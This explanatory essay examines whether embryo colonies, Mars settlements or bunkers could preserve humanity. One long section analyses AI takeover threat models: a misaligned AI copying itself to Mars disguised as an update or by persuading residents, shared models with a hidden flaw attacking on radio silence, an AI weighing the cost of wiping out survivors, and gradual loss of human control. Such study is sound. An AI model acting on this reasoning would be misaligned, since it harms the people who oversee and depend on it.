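In July 2026 a Barcelona team announced that it had kept premature lambs alive in an artificial placenta for as long as 21 days. It regularly keeps them alive for 14, according to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026). One sheep, Gaia, was healthy more than a year after leaving the device, and tests of her brain development were normal. That is encouraging, but one sheep is too few to show how often complications occur.

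Human trials of artificial wombs are close but have been repeatedly delayed. The Philadelphia team's company had raised $100 million by 2023 (Scientific American's *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon*), but American regulators had still not approved a trial by September 2025 (*Location, location, location*, a paper on the legal status of a fetus in such a device). The Barcelona team plans its first human study for 2028–2029 if it finds the money (University of Barcelona's *BCNatal's fetaLife project for extremely preterm infants achieves 21-day survival*). Matt Kemp, who leads the Australian work, expects clinical use to be at least 10 to 15 years away (Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies*, 2026).

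Even success with premature babies would leave a gap of about 126 days, because a baby at 22 weeks of pregnancy is about 140 days past fertilisation and human embryo culture stops at day 14. That gap is nearly half of a pregnancy, and almost every organ forms during it.

The two methods can't simply be extended until they join, because an early embryo has no umbilical cord to put a tube into. It feeds by burrowing into the womb and building a placenta with its mother's tissue. Implantation is the stage of life that scientists know least about, according to Caltech's *Uncovering The Hidden Origins of the Placenta* (2026). Edwards suggests in Cambridge University Press' *Embryo endgames* that embryos could implant in preserved womb tissue kept alive by a machine. In a small precedent from 1988, Carlo Bulletti and colleagues saw a human embryo begin to implant in a surgically removed womb that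 they were supplying with fluid.

AI could speed this up by searching for better nutrient mixtures and spotting problems earlier. But it can't shorten a pregnancy, so each full test in sheep takes five months, and researchers must then wait to see how the lamb develops. A robot nursery would also have to handle every blood clot and infection without human experts. More than 35 researchers work on the Barcelona project, and as many as 150 people have taken part at times, though running a finished device should take fewer.

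### Who would bring up the children?

A baby needs more than food, warmth and medicine. The best evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which studied abandoned children in Romanian institutions. Staff there worked in shifts and looked after many children at once, so most children had no stable caregiver.

The researchers assessed 136 children aged 6 to 31 months. They assigned half of them at random to foster families and the other half to the usual institutional care, and compared both groups with 72 children who had always lived with their own families. Because chance decided who went to a foster family, the children's health at birth can't easily explain the later differences between the two groups. Charles Nelson and colleagues reported the test scores in 2007, and Anna Smyke and colleagues the attachment results in 2010:

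| Group | Score at 42 months | IQ at 54 months | Securely attached at 42 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional care | 77 | 73 | 18% |
| Foster care | 86 | 81 | 49% |
| Own family | 103 | 109 | 65% |

A score of 100 is about average for a child's age. A securely attached child trusts a particular adult for comfort and protection. Children who moved to a foster family before 18 months of age scored 94 on average at 42 months, compared with 80 for those who moved after 30 months. The table probably understates the harm of institutional care, because some children in the institutional group later went to families too.

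The failure of the institutions is strong evidence that babies need responsive, stable care, but weaker evidence that they need it from a human. The institutions failed partly because they had too few staff with too little time. A robot could attend to one child all day and remain that child's caregiver throughout childhood. No one knows whether a baby would form a secure attachment to it.

Animal experiments give some reason to doubt that robots could raise children well. In the 1950s Harry Harlow raised baby monkeys with dummy mothers made of wire or cloth. The babies clung to the cloth ones for comfort, but many grew up unable to mate normally or care for their young. William Mason and Gershon Berkson later found that a moving dummy prevented the constant rocking that monkeys often develop with a motionless one. A machine that responds to a baby might do much better than a doll, although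 those monkeys still had no real mother.

Studies of children with machines are much shorter and gentler. In a 2003 study, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave American babies of about nine months twelve sessions of Mandarin. Those who played with a live speaker learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart, but those who got the same material from recordings learned nothing measurable. This doesn't settle whether babies could learn from a robot, because a robot, unlike a recording, can respond to them.

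Fumihide Tanaka and colleagues put a small humanoid robot in a Californian nursery for 45 sessions over five months. The toddlers, who were under two, came to treat it more like another child than a toy, but lost interest when the researchers made its behaviour predictable. Some older children confide in machines. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion, and a third had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation.

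All these children went home to people. Edwards expects android guardians, farm animals and a group of "sibling" colonists to give the colony's children some emotional security, and says that designers would test everything thoroughly on Earth first. The siblings might well help. A complete test, however, would require raising children without human adults, which no ethics board is likely to allow. Researchers could give robots a growing share of the care in ordinary families and study the results, but those children would still have their parents.

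Robots might have to raise only the first generation from embryos. If they raised twenty children, the women among them could later carry more of the embryos, and the group could bring up the next generation. That would limit the experiment to one small group, but it would put heavy pressure on the women to have children.

### Is it fair to the children?

Szocik (2021), in *Humanity should colonize space in order to survive*, accepts that embryo settlement could be a rational and effective way to preserve the species if the technology worked. He still opposes it on ethical grounds and denies that it would save humanity in the sense that matters. According to Edwards, Szocik wants some living people to survive and pass on their story, because children raised without them might feel no connection to humanity. Edwards replies that the break between generations would be short and that the androids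 could teach the children about Earth. Androids that can teach a child to speak and trust can probably teach history too, so this objection largely depends on whether they can raise children successfully.

Consent is a harder problem. No child agrees to be born, but most have parents who can be held responsible for what happens to them. The designers of an embryo mission might have been dead for thousands of years by the time the children could object. They would also have committed the children to an upbringing that is, by any ordinary standard, an experiment, with no way to withdraw.

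What Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem complicates this objection. Without the mission these children would never exist, so it is hard to say that the mission made them worse off unless their lives were so bad that never living would have been better. Many philosophers think it can still be wrong to create someone who will predictably suffer, even if the person is glad to be alive. Parents who could have a healthier child by waiting a year usually have a good reason to wait, and so would the designers of a mission that could leave later with better-tested machines.

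If 23.4% of embryos survived the first two weeks, as in the human experiments, and half of those reached birth, a thousand births would take about 8,500 embryos, and about 7,500 of them would die. Edwards calls such losses regrettable but worth accepting for the survival of the species, and suggests carrying eggs and sperm instead for people who object to storing embryos. That would avoid leaving embryos frozen forever, but embryos would still die during development.

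Most people care more about children who are born ill or become disturbed. Edwards would introduce other animals before humans and, if infants did badly, would delay further human births until the machines had found the cause. That delay would protect later children but not those already born. Problems can also take years to appear. If a nursery produced 20 babies a year and its robots noticed a serious developmental delay only when the first children were 42 months old, it would already have 70 children with the same upbringing.

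Edwards' main reply is that humanity will eventually die out without such missions, because no bunker can outlast every natural disaster. Some people think a future with humans in it is enormously valuable, and for them preventing extinction could justify serious risks to a few children. Others see no duty to create people who would otherwise never exist, and think a future without humans would harm nobody.

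The reply also works only when there is no alternative. It is much weaker for a starship that leaves while billions of people are alive and have time to improve the wombs and the robots. An automatic ark in orbit could wait until everyone on Earth had died, but if it mistook a long radio silence for extinction, it would put children through a robot upbringing while people who could have raised them were still alive.

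## Would a refuge protect anyone from AI itself?

A refuge would probably fail against a misaligned AI that could defeat humanity on Earth and had a reason to leave no survivors. It could do much more against an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, even one that AI had helped to cause.

### What Hassabis told Musk

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited Musk's rocket factory. Musk explained that settling Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and he soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

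In Hassabis' own account, which Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes, he remembers telling Musk that Mars wouldn't help if AI was what went wrong, because an AI could easily get there too, perhaps through communication systems. In Isaacson's version, by contrast, AI is one more reason to have a backup. The *New York Times* account that Gizmodo quotes matches Hassabis' version.

The investor Peter Thiel also tells the story, and says Musk didn't grasp the point until 2024 (New Savanna (2025)). By then, Thiel claims, Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a place to build a new society, because the American government and "woke AI" would follow the settlers (UnHerd (2025)). The date is doubtful because Musk had already said in 2014 that an AI apocalypse would more likely than not follow people from Earth, according to Popular Science's *Elon Musk*.

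Musk has given different answers since. In 2023 he told Isaacson that AI had made getting to Mars "far more pressing". In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a hostile AI wouldn't follow people there. Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that it mattered to spread consciousness and intelligence, most of which would be artificial. He added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to come along. Two months later he told a jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune (2026)).

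IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that Musk thought humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. In December he again named uncontrolled AI as a threat to humanity, alongside natural disasters and world war, according to Kommersant. The Russian state outlet Vesti added that he wanted archives of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space.

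These statements are easier to reconcile if Musk wants a backup for intelligence in general. A Mars run by AI would serve that purpose even if nobody was alive there, but it would not be a refuge.

### The objection in full

The argument against refuges has three premises:

1. A misaligned AI able to defeat humanity on Earth could also reach any refuge.
2. It would have a reason to, because survivors might shut it down or build a rival.
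3. A settlement that depends on AI and robots may already contain the same systems.

If so, the refuge fails when people need it. Together, the first two premises are enough to establish this, and the third might be enough alone. The Scientific American opinion article that ranks pandemic preparedness above Mars similarly argues that a settlement would not much reduce the total risk of extinction, partly because rogue AI might follow the settlers.

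### Could the AI get there?

Software can reach Mars much faster than a spacecraft. In 2024 a NASA laser sent test data to Earth at 25 megabits a second from a probe about 226 million kilometres away, roughly the average distance to Mars. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A link to Mars at that speed would carry it in

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 25,000,000 bits per second = 320,000 seconds,

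or less than four days. But a computer on Mars would also have to run the file. The AI would need to disguise it as an update, exploit a flaw in the settlement's software or persuade a resident to install it.

A physical attack would take months or years to arrive, but wrecking a settlement is far easier than building one. A one-tonne block of metal hitting Mars at 6 kilometres per second would release as much energy as about four tonnes of explosive. It would need guidance but no landing system, whereas the settlers would have had to land thousands of tonnes of equipment safely.

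Refuges on Earth are closer and easier to search for than space settlements. Beckstead expected a hostile superintelligence to find and destroy them. A sealed shelter's waste heat could reveal its position, and a submarine is hard to spot at sea but eventually needs a port.

The premise is weakest for an AI that can kill but can't maintain itself. An AI might kill nearly everyone with one well-designed germ, but it would need a workforce of robots to keep power stations and chip factories running without people. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) considers a related case in which AI weapons start a nuclear war that destroys both humans and AI. A refuge could outlast an AI that ruined its own power supply, but an AI that planned better would wait until it had the robots to maintain itself.

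### Would it have a reason to?

Garrett suggests that a superintelligence might eliminate its makers because they use energy and space that it could use for computing. This motive would give it little reason to attack Mars, where a thousand people would use little of either. The fear of rivals is a stronger motive, because people who had built one AI could build another that might compete with the first.

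Suppose p is the chance that the survivors ever cause serious trouble, V is what the AI would lose if they did, and C is the cost of attacking them. An attack is worthwhile for the AI when

p × V > C.

If V is nearly everything the AI could ever achieve and C is a few rockets, a one-in-a-million chance of trouble from a settlement could be enough reason to act against it. But an AI that gives little weight to the distant future, or whose goals concern only Earth, might ignore a small settlement for decades.

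A refuge would matter only if an AI were hostile or careless enough to kill everyone on Earth but still left the refuge alone. Few goals seem likely to lead an AI to do both. An AI could be barred from space but free to kill people on Earth, though that would be a strange way to design one.

Musk hopes that an AI built to understand the universe would preserve people because they are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that such an AI might find its own creations even more interesting. If Musk is right, the AI would have the same reason to spare people on Earth, so they wouldn't need a refuge from it.

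### The AI that is already inside

Patel also pointed out that Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, would be on the ship to Mars. An attacker would not have to send anything if the settlement already ran on the same model. If a hidden flaw led the model to attack people once it calculated that it could win, copies on Earth and Mars could act the same way without exchanging a message. The copy on Mars could treat sudden radio silence as the signal to attack.

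This would be a common-cause failure. Shared updates and chips can also cause one without a hostile AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. It hit otherwise unrelated airlines, hospitals and banks, and many of the computers had to be repaired by hand.

A settlement could buy its AI from a different company. Let β be the chance that whatever went wrong with AI on Earth also affects the settlement's AI, and f the chance that the settlement's AI fails for some other reason. The chance of failure after a disaster on Earth is then

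P(F given E) = β + (1 − β) × f.

If both places used the same model, β might be close to 1 and the backup almost worthless. If f is 10%, an AI with β of 0.5 would fail in 55% of cases, and one with β of 0.1 would fail in 19%. Getting β that low would be difficult, because AI companies use similar methods, train on much of the same text and buy chips from a few suppliers.

SpaceX's plans would increase the overlap. In July 2026 the company applied to launch 100,000 satellites, partly to supply computing power to billions of AI devices on Earth and the Moon, according to *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026). Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told the *New York Post* that the robots then wouldn't each need a very capable AI on board. Shared computing is cheaper and makes the robots lighter, but whoever controlled the satellites could stop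 or redirect every robot in a lunar settlement at once.

Musk expects AI to run mainly in space by the beginning of the next decade (Ma (2026)). He told Patel he would like a launcher on the Moon to fire a billion tonnes or more of AI satellites into deep space each year. If anything like that happened, the Moon would be one of the worst places to hide from AI. Robots on Mars could not rely on the same satellites for quick decisions because the signals would take too long to arrive, but their local computers might run the same models and install the same updates.

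### What would isolation cost?

The obvious remedy is to disconnect the refuge from outside networks, but this is harder than it sounds. In 2008 NASA confirmed that laptops on the International Space Station had a computer worm, although the station had no direct internet connection at the time. The worm, which had probably arrived on a memory card or on one of the laptops, was designed to steal passwords for online games and did no serious harm.

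An AI could reach a settlement through cargo as well as by radio. Imported replacement equipment would contain software and chips, and nobody could check every transistor in a modern processor. Only a settlement that had stopped taking deliveries, or accepted nothing with electronics in it, could isolate itself completely.

Isolation would also cut the settlement off from engineers and doctors on Earth. As a compromise, the settlement could accept text for people to read but refuse all software. Residents could still get medical advice and news, but an AI could also use text to persuade them to connect the settlement's computers to an outside network.

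The settlement could keep a model that had worked well for years and never update it. This would protect against a bad update, but not against a flaw the model already had. It would also leave the residents with old software while AI on Earth kept improving.

A stricter rule would allow simple controllers but no capable AI. The settlement would then have less labour, and might need about twice as many settlers as one whose robots did half the heavy work. The residents would also have to learn the trades that AI was meant to handle. Doing without AI is much easier on an island than on Mars, but a hostile AI could also reach an island much more easily.

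### Pandemics, wars and slow loss of control

AI could cause a catastrophe without taking over, and the value of a refuge depends on how.

| Danger | Bunker or island on Earth | Self-sufficient settlement on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Weak; might outlast an AI that can't maintain itself | Weak; harder to attack but probably full of similar AI |
| Pandemic that people engineer with AI's help | Good with filtered air or strict quarantine | Good, at far greater cost |
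| Nuclear war that AI hastens | Good if remote, stocked and already occupied | Good |
| Gradual loss of human control | Very little | Very little, and perhaps worse than staying on Earth |

Refuges have their best case against an engineered pandemic. A germ can't search for survivors, guess a password or decide to try again, so physical barriers and distance work. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives a way to think about how AI might increase the danger. Suppose E people or groups are able to release a germ that ends civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year. With E at one million and P at one in a billion, the yearly chance is about 0.1%, and half of all such civilisations would fall silent within

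0.693 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.000000001) ≈ 700 years.

If AI gave ten times as many people the ability, that would shrink to about 70 years. Refuges that preserved humanity in nine attacks out of ten would return the yearly risk of extinction to its previous level, though they would prevent few of the deaths. The values of E and P are only examples, and safeguards on AI models could reduce both.

A refuge would protect people much less if an AI released the germ itself, as Garrett imagines. Human attackers would probably die in their own pandemic or lose the means to continue, but a surviving AI could make a second germ to get past the filters, or send robots to break them.

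War is a more immediate danger because it doesn't require a superintelligence. Garrett expects rival groups to use AI as a weapon first, and warns that AI's speed could escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended. A nuclear war that began this way would produce the same soot and fallout as any other, so a remote island with enough food would still be a good refuge. But there might be less warning, and if a crisis became a full nuclear exchange within an hour, only people already living in the refuge would be safe. Refuges aboard military submarines might also be targets.

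A gradual loss of control would give no warning, so there would be no clear moment to retreat to a refuge. Companies and governments might hand AI one decision after another because it made each of them better or faster, until people could no longer take the decisions back. People might stay alive and comfortable but permanently lose their say over the future, which would still be an existential catastrophe. Musk told Patel that he doesn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and mentioned that humans have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees.

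Settlers on Mars might lose control to AI sooner than people on Earth. If AI ran their air supply, they could not switch the AI off to settle a disagreement. A community could better protect itself by keeping the skills to feed, heal and govern itself without AI, and it could do that in an ordinary valley. Even then, it would stay free only as long as the AI outside left it alone.

### Which would come first?

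A bunker takes a few years to build and doesn't need advanced AI. A self-sufficient settlement takes much longer, and Garrett argues that superintelligence will come first. Superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a settlement might need many decades or even centuries to become self-sufficient. AI developers mainly need data and computing power, but space engineers also have to deal with limits on energy and materials and with a hostile environment.

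Recent history supports this. In 2010, Hassabis planned for DeepMind to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In June 2026 he said at Stanford that the plan had broadly gone "unbelievably well" (McDowell, 2026). SpaceX has still not sent a Starship to Mars.

AI could speed up the settlement, as Garrett accepts, but that doesn't solve the timing problem. An AI able to design, build and run a self-sufficient town on another planet within twenty years would probably be capable enough to be dangerous. It would also exist for those twenty years before the town was ready.

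How much this matters depends on when the danger is greatest. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 1% in every year after such an AI appears. About 29% of the takeover risk in the first century would then come before a twenty-year settlement project was finished. But the early years may be the most dangerous, because people will have had little practice at controlling such systems. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every five years, about 94% of the risk would come before the project was finished.

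The builders also face a dilemma about relying on AI to build the settlement and run its air supply. The settlement is unsafe from the first day if they can't trust the AI, but if they can, a takeover is less likely and they need the settlement less. The best solution would be to use AI that is good at engineering but not capable enough to take over, and to finish before anyone builds a more capable one. The main obstacle is the lack of robots that can build off Earth.

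### Does the silence of the sky tell us anything?

Garrett uses this race to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He proposes that AI is a Great Filter, a barrier that stops nearly all intelligent life from lasting long or spreading far. The evidence comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of civilisations in our galaxy that are sending radio signals. With optimistic values for how often life and intelligence arise, it reduces to

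N ≈ 0.01 × L,

where L is how many years a civilisation keeps transmitting. If AI typically ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years, only one or two would be transmitting at any time, which fits the silence.

Many other explanations fit the silence equally well. The 0.01 combines about 0.1 for stars and planets with another 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower for the last three. If those three multiply to one in a million, a civilisation could transmit for a million years and N would still be only 0.1. The silence would then not be evidence about AI. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* explains the same silence with engineered germs.

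Garrett concedes that an AI that outlived its makers would also be well suited to space travel. If such takeovers are common, the machines of these AIs should therefore be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation with AI and automated industry would have good reasons to send out at least a few quiet probes, archives or seed factories, for example to preserve knowledge or to study rare planets with life. Astronomers might not notice them, so the lack of any sighting doesn't assure us that a hostile AI would stay on its own planet.

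Besides regulating AI, Garrett still recommends settling other planets, because survivors on one world could learn from a disaster on another. He does not explain what would stop a superintelligence from following the settlers. His argument works best if AI destroys itself along with its makers, for instance in a nuclear war. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars could then survive, provided the settlers had finished it in time and their own AI did not have the same flaw.

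## Could space settlements create new dangers?

For a long time, a Mars town that depended on supplies from Earth would be too weak to threaten it. Many powerful, independent worlds could be far more dangerous because they might go to war, and some critics think they would make extinction more likely than staying on Earth would. Even without war, self-copying machines might spread beyond anyone's control, and having a backup might make leaders less careful with Earth.

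### Deudney's case against settling space

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space settlement threatens humanity on a scale comparable to nuclear war. Military planners already use space as a route for long-range missiles, which in his view has made nuclear war more likely. His case against settlements has three main premises:

1. A society that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it.
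2. Independent worlds would compete as states do on Earth, with no authority above them.
3. Rivalry with those worlds would weaken the treaties that restrain dangerous technology on Earth.

Deudney also fears that a threatened Earth might unite under an oppressive world government, that settlers might become a hostile new species, and that settling more worlds would create more dangers that nobody can foresee. He would put off settlement for at least several centuries.

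In 1964 the astronomers Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed capturing an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres across as a "planetoid bomb". They expected it to release the energy of several million megatons of explosive, whereas the largest nuclear bomb ever tested released about 50. Open Forum's *Planet wars* describes the plan, but Deudney wrote it before NASA's DART spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022. The collision shortened Dimorphos' orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour, which showed that people can now move an asteroid at least slightly.

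Deudney wants to keep asteroid defence because another large impact is certain eventually. He would give a group of leading states the sole legal right to change asteroids' orbits and keep private companies out. He accepts that several states would be left with the weapon if the group broke up.

### Would asteroids make good weapons?

The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* argues that nuclear weapons are better than redirected asteroids for almost any attack, because they are easier to hide and can hit a chosen target at a chosen time. An asteroid may not pass near a particular target for centuries, and astronomers would probably notice a change in its course long before it arrived.

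Hitting Earth is harder than missing it. If an asteroid is heading for the centre of the Earth, defenders have to shift its path by roughly Earth's radius, or 6,400 kilometres. Astronomers class large asteroids as potentially hazardous if their orbits come within about 7.5 million kilometres of Earth's. Turning a pass at that distance into a direct hit would take a shift

7,500,000 ÷ 6,400 ≈ 1,200

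times as large, with much greater accuracy. An attacker could look for an asteroid that passes closer, but there are fewer of those. The Space Review accepts that aiming may become practical if asteroid mining grows into a large industry. It also warns that a spy inside a tracking organisation could hide the new course, and suggests several independent tracking networks.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is convincing for a government that wants to win a war, but less so for a group that wants to kill everyone, because such a group might not care about precision or timing. Natural impacts large enough to threaten extinction are so rare that even a very small chance of a deliberate one could outweigh the benefit of learning to deflect asteroids.

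Deudney doesn't estimate that chance. The Space Review complains that he never puts numbers on the threats he describes or compares them with the dangers humanity would face without settlements. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a review by an opponent of the book, finds little support for Deudney's prediction that his own policies would work better. A reviewer in The New Atlantis thinks that each argument is strong but that together they would rule out almost any course of action.

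His prediction about world government is also uncertain. The Space Review points out that North and South Korea developed very different governments in similar circumstances, so an outside threat doesn't make dictatorship inevitable. Such a threat may still make dictatorship more likely, and South Korea was under authoritarian rule for much of the period before 1987.

### Torres's argument from fear

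The philosopher Émile Torres, who drew on Deudney's work, argues that worlds could end up at war even if they all wanted peace. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) sets out Torres's reasoning:

1. People on different worlds will grow apart as they evolve, alter their bodies and brains, and develop new beliefs.
2. They will then find it hard to trust each other. Each world will arm to protect itself, and the others will see its weapons as preparation for an attack.
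3. No government can keep the peace across such distances.
4. The threat of retaliation won't keep it either, because victims may not know who attacked them and some weapons may leave nobody to retaliate.
5. A world that fears a future attack therefore has a reason to strike first.

No police force could work across the distances between stars. Gliese 581 is 20.4 light years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to get there, and Earth would wait another 20 years to hear that it had arrived.

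The philosopher John Danaher replies in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) that these premises show only that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war. He thinks isolation might even reduce conflict, because worlds that share no resources have little to fight over. This answers worries about competition well, but Torres's argument also depends on fear, and people on distant worlds could still fear weapons they had never seen.

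In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in more detail. He argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars, since their supplies would be nearby and attackers would have to bring everything with them. Plunder would be pointless because defenders could destroy whatever the attackers wanted, and billions of other stars would be undefended. Ćirković also rejects Torres's suggestion of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, because scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release.

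Defenders may well have the advantage against an invasion, but destroying a settlement is much easier than invading it. Torres adds that defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and that one period of weakness could be enough for an attack to succeed.

Wars might also become more common as the number of worlds grows, because more pairs of worlds could fight. With n worlds, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two worlds make one pair and 100 make 4,950. But a war between two of the 100 would leave 98 others, and humanity would die out only if the fighting spread to every world or someone had a weapon that could reach them all.

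### One Mars town or many worlds?

Most of these premises don't apply to a single small settlement:

| Premise | One Mars town supplied by Earth | Many independent worlds |
|---|---|---|
| People grow too far apart to trust each other | Unlikely for generations | Plausible over a long time |
| Distance prevents a shared government | Doubtful, as messages take 3 to 22 minutes | Plausible between stars, doubtful within the Solar System |
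| Outsiders can't see what weapons a world is making | Partly true | Probably true |
| Trade doesn't restrain anyone | False, because Earth could stop deliveries | Possible |
| Settlers could destroy Earth | False for a long time, except perhaps with a germ | Possible |
| A first strike could prevent retaliation | True only if Earth attacks | Unknown |

European empires governed colonies when letters took months to arrive, although some colonies eventually fought for independence. Ćirković considers communication delays of minutes or hours trivial and calls the idea that a Mars colony would lead to deadly conflict "unsupported".

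The town's own ships would make poor weapons. A Starship and its cargo, with a total mass of 220 tonnes, would hit Earth's atmosphere at about 12 kilometres per second if it came straight from Mars. Its energy would be

½ × 220,000 kg × (12,000 m/s)² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ joules,

or about 3.8 kilotons of explosive. That is a quarter of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and the atmosphere would absorb much of it. Earth could destroy the town with far less effort, or simply stop sending spare parts.

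Dependence on Earth would therefore strongly discourage a settlement from going to war, but a refuge is meant to become self-sufficient, and it would then have less to lose. Torres also doubts that trade would keep the peace, because nothing guarantees that distant worlds would trade.

Loss of oversight could become a problem much earlier than war. A laboratory could make a dangerous germ before its settlement had a million people, and inspectors from Earth could set out for Mars only about every 26 months. The Space Review describes isolation as an advantage because the vacuum of space could contain a research accident. Isolation would help much less if someone deliberately made a germ and sent it to Earth in a sealed container. Resident inspectors would be a sensible condition for allowing research on dangerous germs on Mars.

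### Machines that keep copying themselves

A factory that can build more factories might keep building them after its owners want it to stop. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits the physicist Freeman Dyson with one of the earliest warnings, in 1972. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no cautious civilisation would build self-copying space probes, because a copying error could turn them against their makers or remove the limits on their growth. In the extreme case Ellery describes, about 150 generations of probes would consume the galaxy over millions of years, and the resulting 10⁴⁷ or so probes would then feed on each other.

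A lunar factory would be far easier to contain because its machines would weigh tonnes, need a lot of power and be unable to leave the Moon without rockets. They could still use up scarce ice or cover land that other people needed.

Engineers have proposed several limits:

| Limit | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld parts or materials | People supply something that every copy needs | The machines might find a substitute |
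| Broadcast instructions | The machines store no full plan and follow orders sent by radio | Whoever controls the transmitter controls them all |
| A cap on generations | Each copy can make fewer generations than its parent | Someone could reset the counter |
| Error checking | A machine with a damaged plan can't copy itself | It doesn't stop deliberate changes |
| No learning or messages between machines | The machines can't change their behaviour or pool their computing power | They cope less well with surprises |

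*To evolve or not to evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) combines several of these controls. Besides the salt that Earth could withhold, Ellery's lunar factory needs tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which people on the Moon could cut off. The second control matters for a refuge because it would still work if the refuge lost contact with Earth. For the same reason, the refuge would need its own transmitter to broadcast instructions.

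*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) further develops the cap on generations, which is modeled on the limit on how many times most human cells can divide. Starting from a single probe, 37 doublings would produce about 137 billion probes, or roughly one for every star in the galaxy, so a cap could allow exploration without endless growth.

Checking the plan for errors is also easy. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) says that the physicist Frank Tipler suggested such checks before Sagan and Newman wrote, and that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number calculated from the plan that usually changes if the plan does. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random error in 4.3 billion. If one copy in a million had a damaged plan, 100 billion copies would include 100,000 damaged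 ones, and the check would almost certainly catch them all.

Hardware errors can build up even when the software is perfect. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) suggests that small faults in cutting and welding could eventually produce a probe that reaches its star but can't reproduce. Such faults are not a reliable safeguard, though, because the probes can keep multiplying even if many copies fail.

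Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent than an accident. A person or a misaligned AI with control of the factory could change the plan and calculate a new checksum to match. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that a machine's ability to copy itself is a poor measure of how easily it could escape control or be misused. A factory that can't copy itself but can make weapons may be more dangerous than one that can copy itself only when people supply its chips.

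### Would a backup make people careless?

Moral hazard means taking less care because something, such as insurance, protects you from the consequences. For example, seat belts might encourage some drivers to go faster, as the economist Gernot Wagner notes in *Geoengineering*.

A small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit of a refuge. Suppose the refuge would save humanity in a share r of the catastrophes that would otherwise kill everyone, but carelessness makes those catastrophes more likely by a share g. The risk of extinction falls only if

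(1 + g) × (1 − r) < 1.

If r is 10%, g has to be below about 11% for the risk of extinction to fall. If g is 5%, that risk would fall by 5.5%, but catastrophes that kill nearly everyone would become 5% more likely.

There is no good direct evidence of how refuges affect people's behaviour. The closest comparison is solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight into space. Critics fear that having it as a backup would weaken efforts to cut emissions, a problem known as moral hazard. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found that balanced information about geoengineering did not reduce average support for cutting emissions. However, SRM360's *Facts and Myths* lists an experimental game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) in which the expectation of moral hazard undermined efforts to limit climate change.

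Wagner thinks moral hazard is real and that vested interests will use geoengineering as an excuse to do too little about emissions, though he still supports geoengineering research (*Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*). For refuges, his point about vested interests matters more than average opinion does. Geoengineering would affect everyone, but a refuge for 1,000 people gives hardly anyone else a reason to worry less about extinction. The danger comes from people who expect a place in the refuge and can also influence the risk, such as presidents and the owners of AI companies.

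American leaders have had bunkers for decades, including Raven Rock, Mount Weather and Cheyenne Mountain, which NTI describes. These leaders have avoided nuclear war so far, but nobody knows whether they would have been more careful without the bunkers.

Private bunker buyers seem to be reacting to danger. The head of a Texas bunker company told Fortune (2024) that COVID lockdowns and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had increased sales. Fortune also reported a forecast that the market for bomb and fallout shelters would grow from $137 million in 2023 to $175 million by 2030, or about 3.6% a year. These figures don't show whether owners care less about preventing disasters after they buy. *Why billionaires building doomsday bunkers can't predict the next global catastrophe*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, calls the bunkers an attempt to opt out of a shared fate, but this is an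 interpretation of the owners' motives and not evidence of how they behave.

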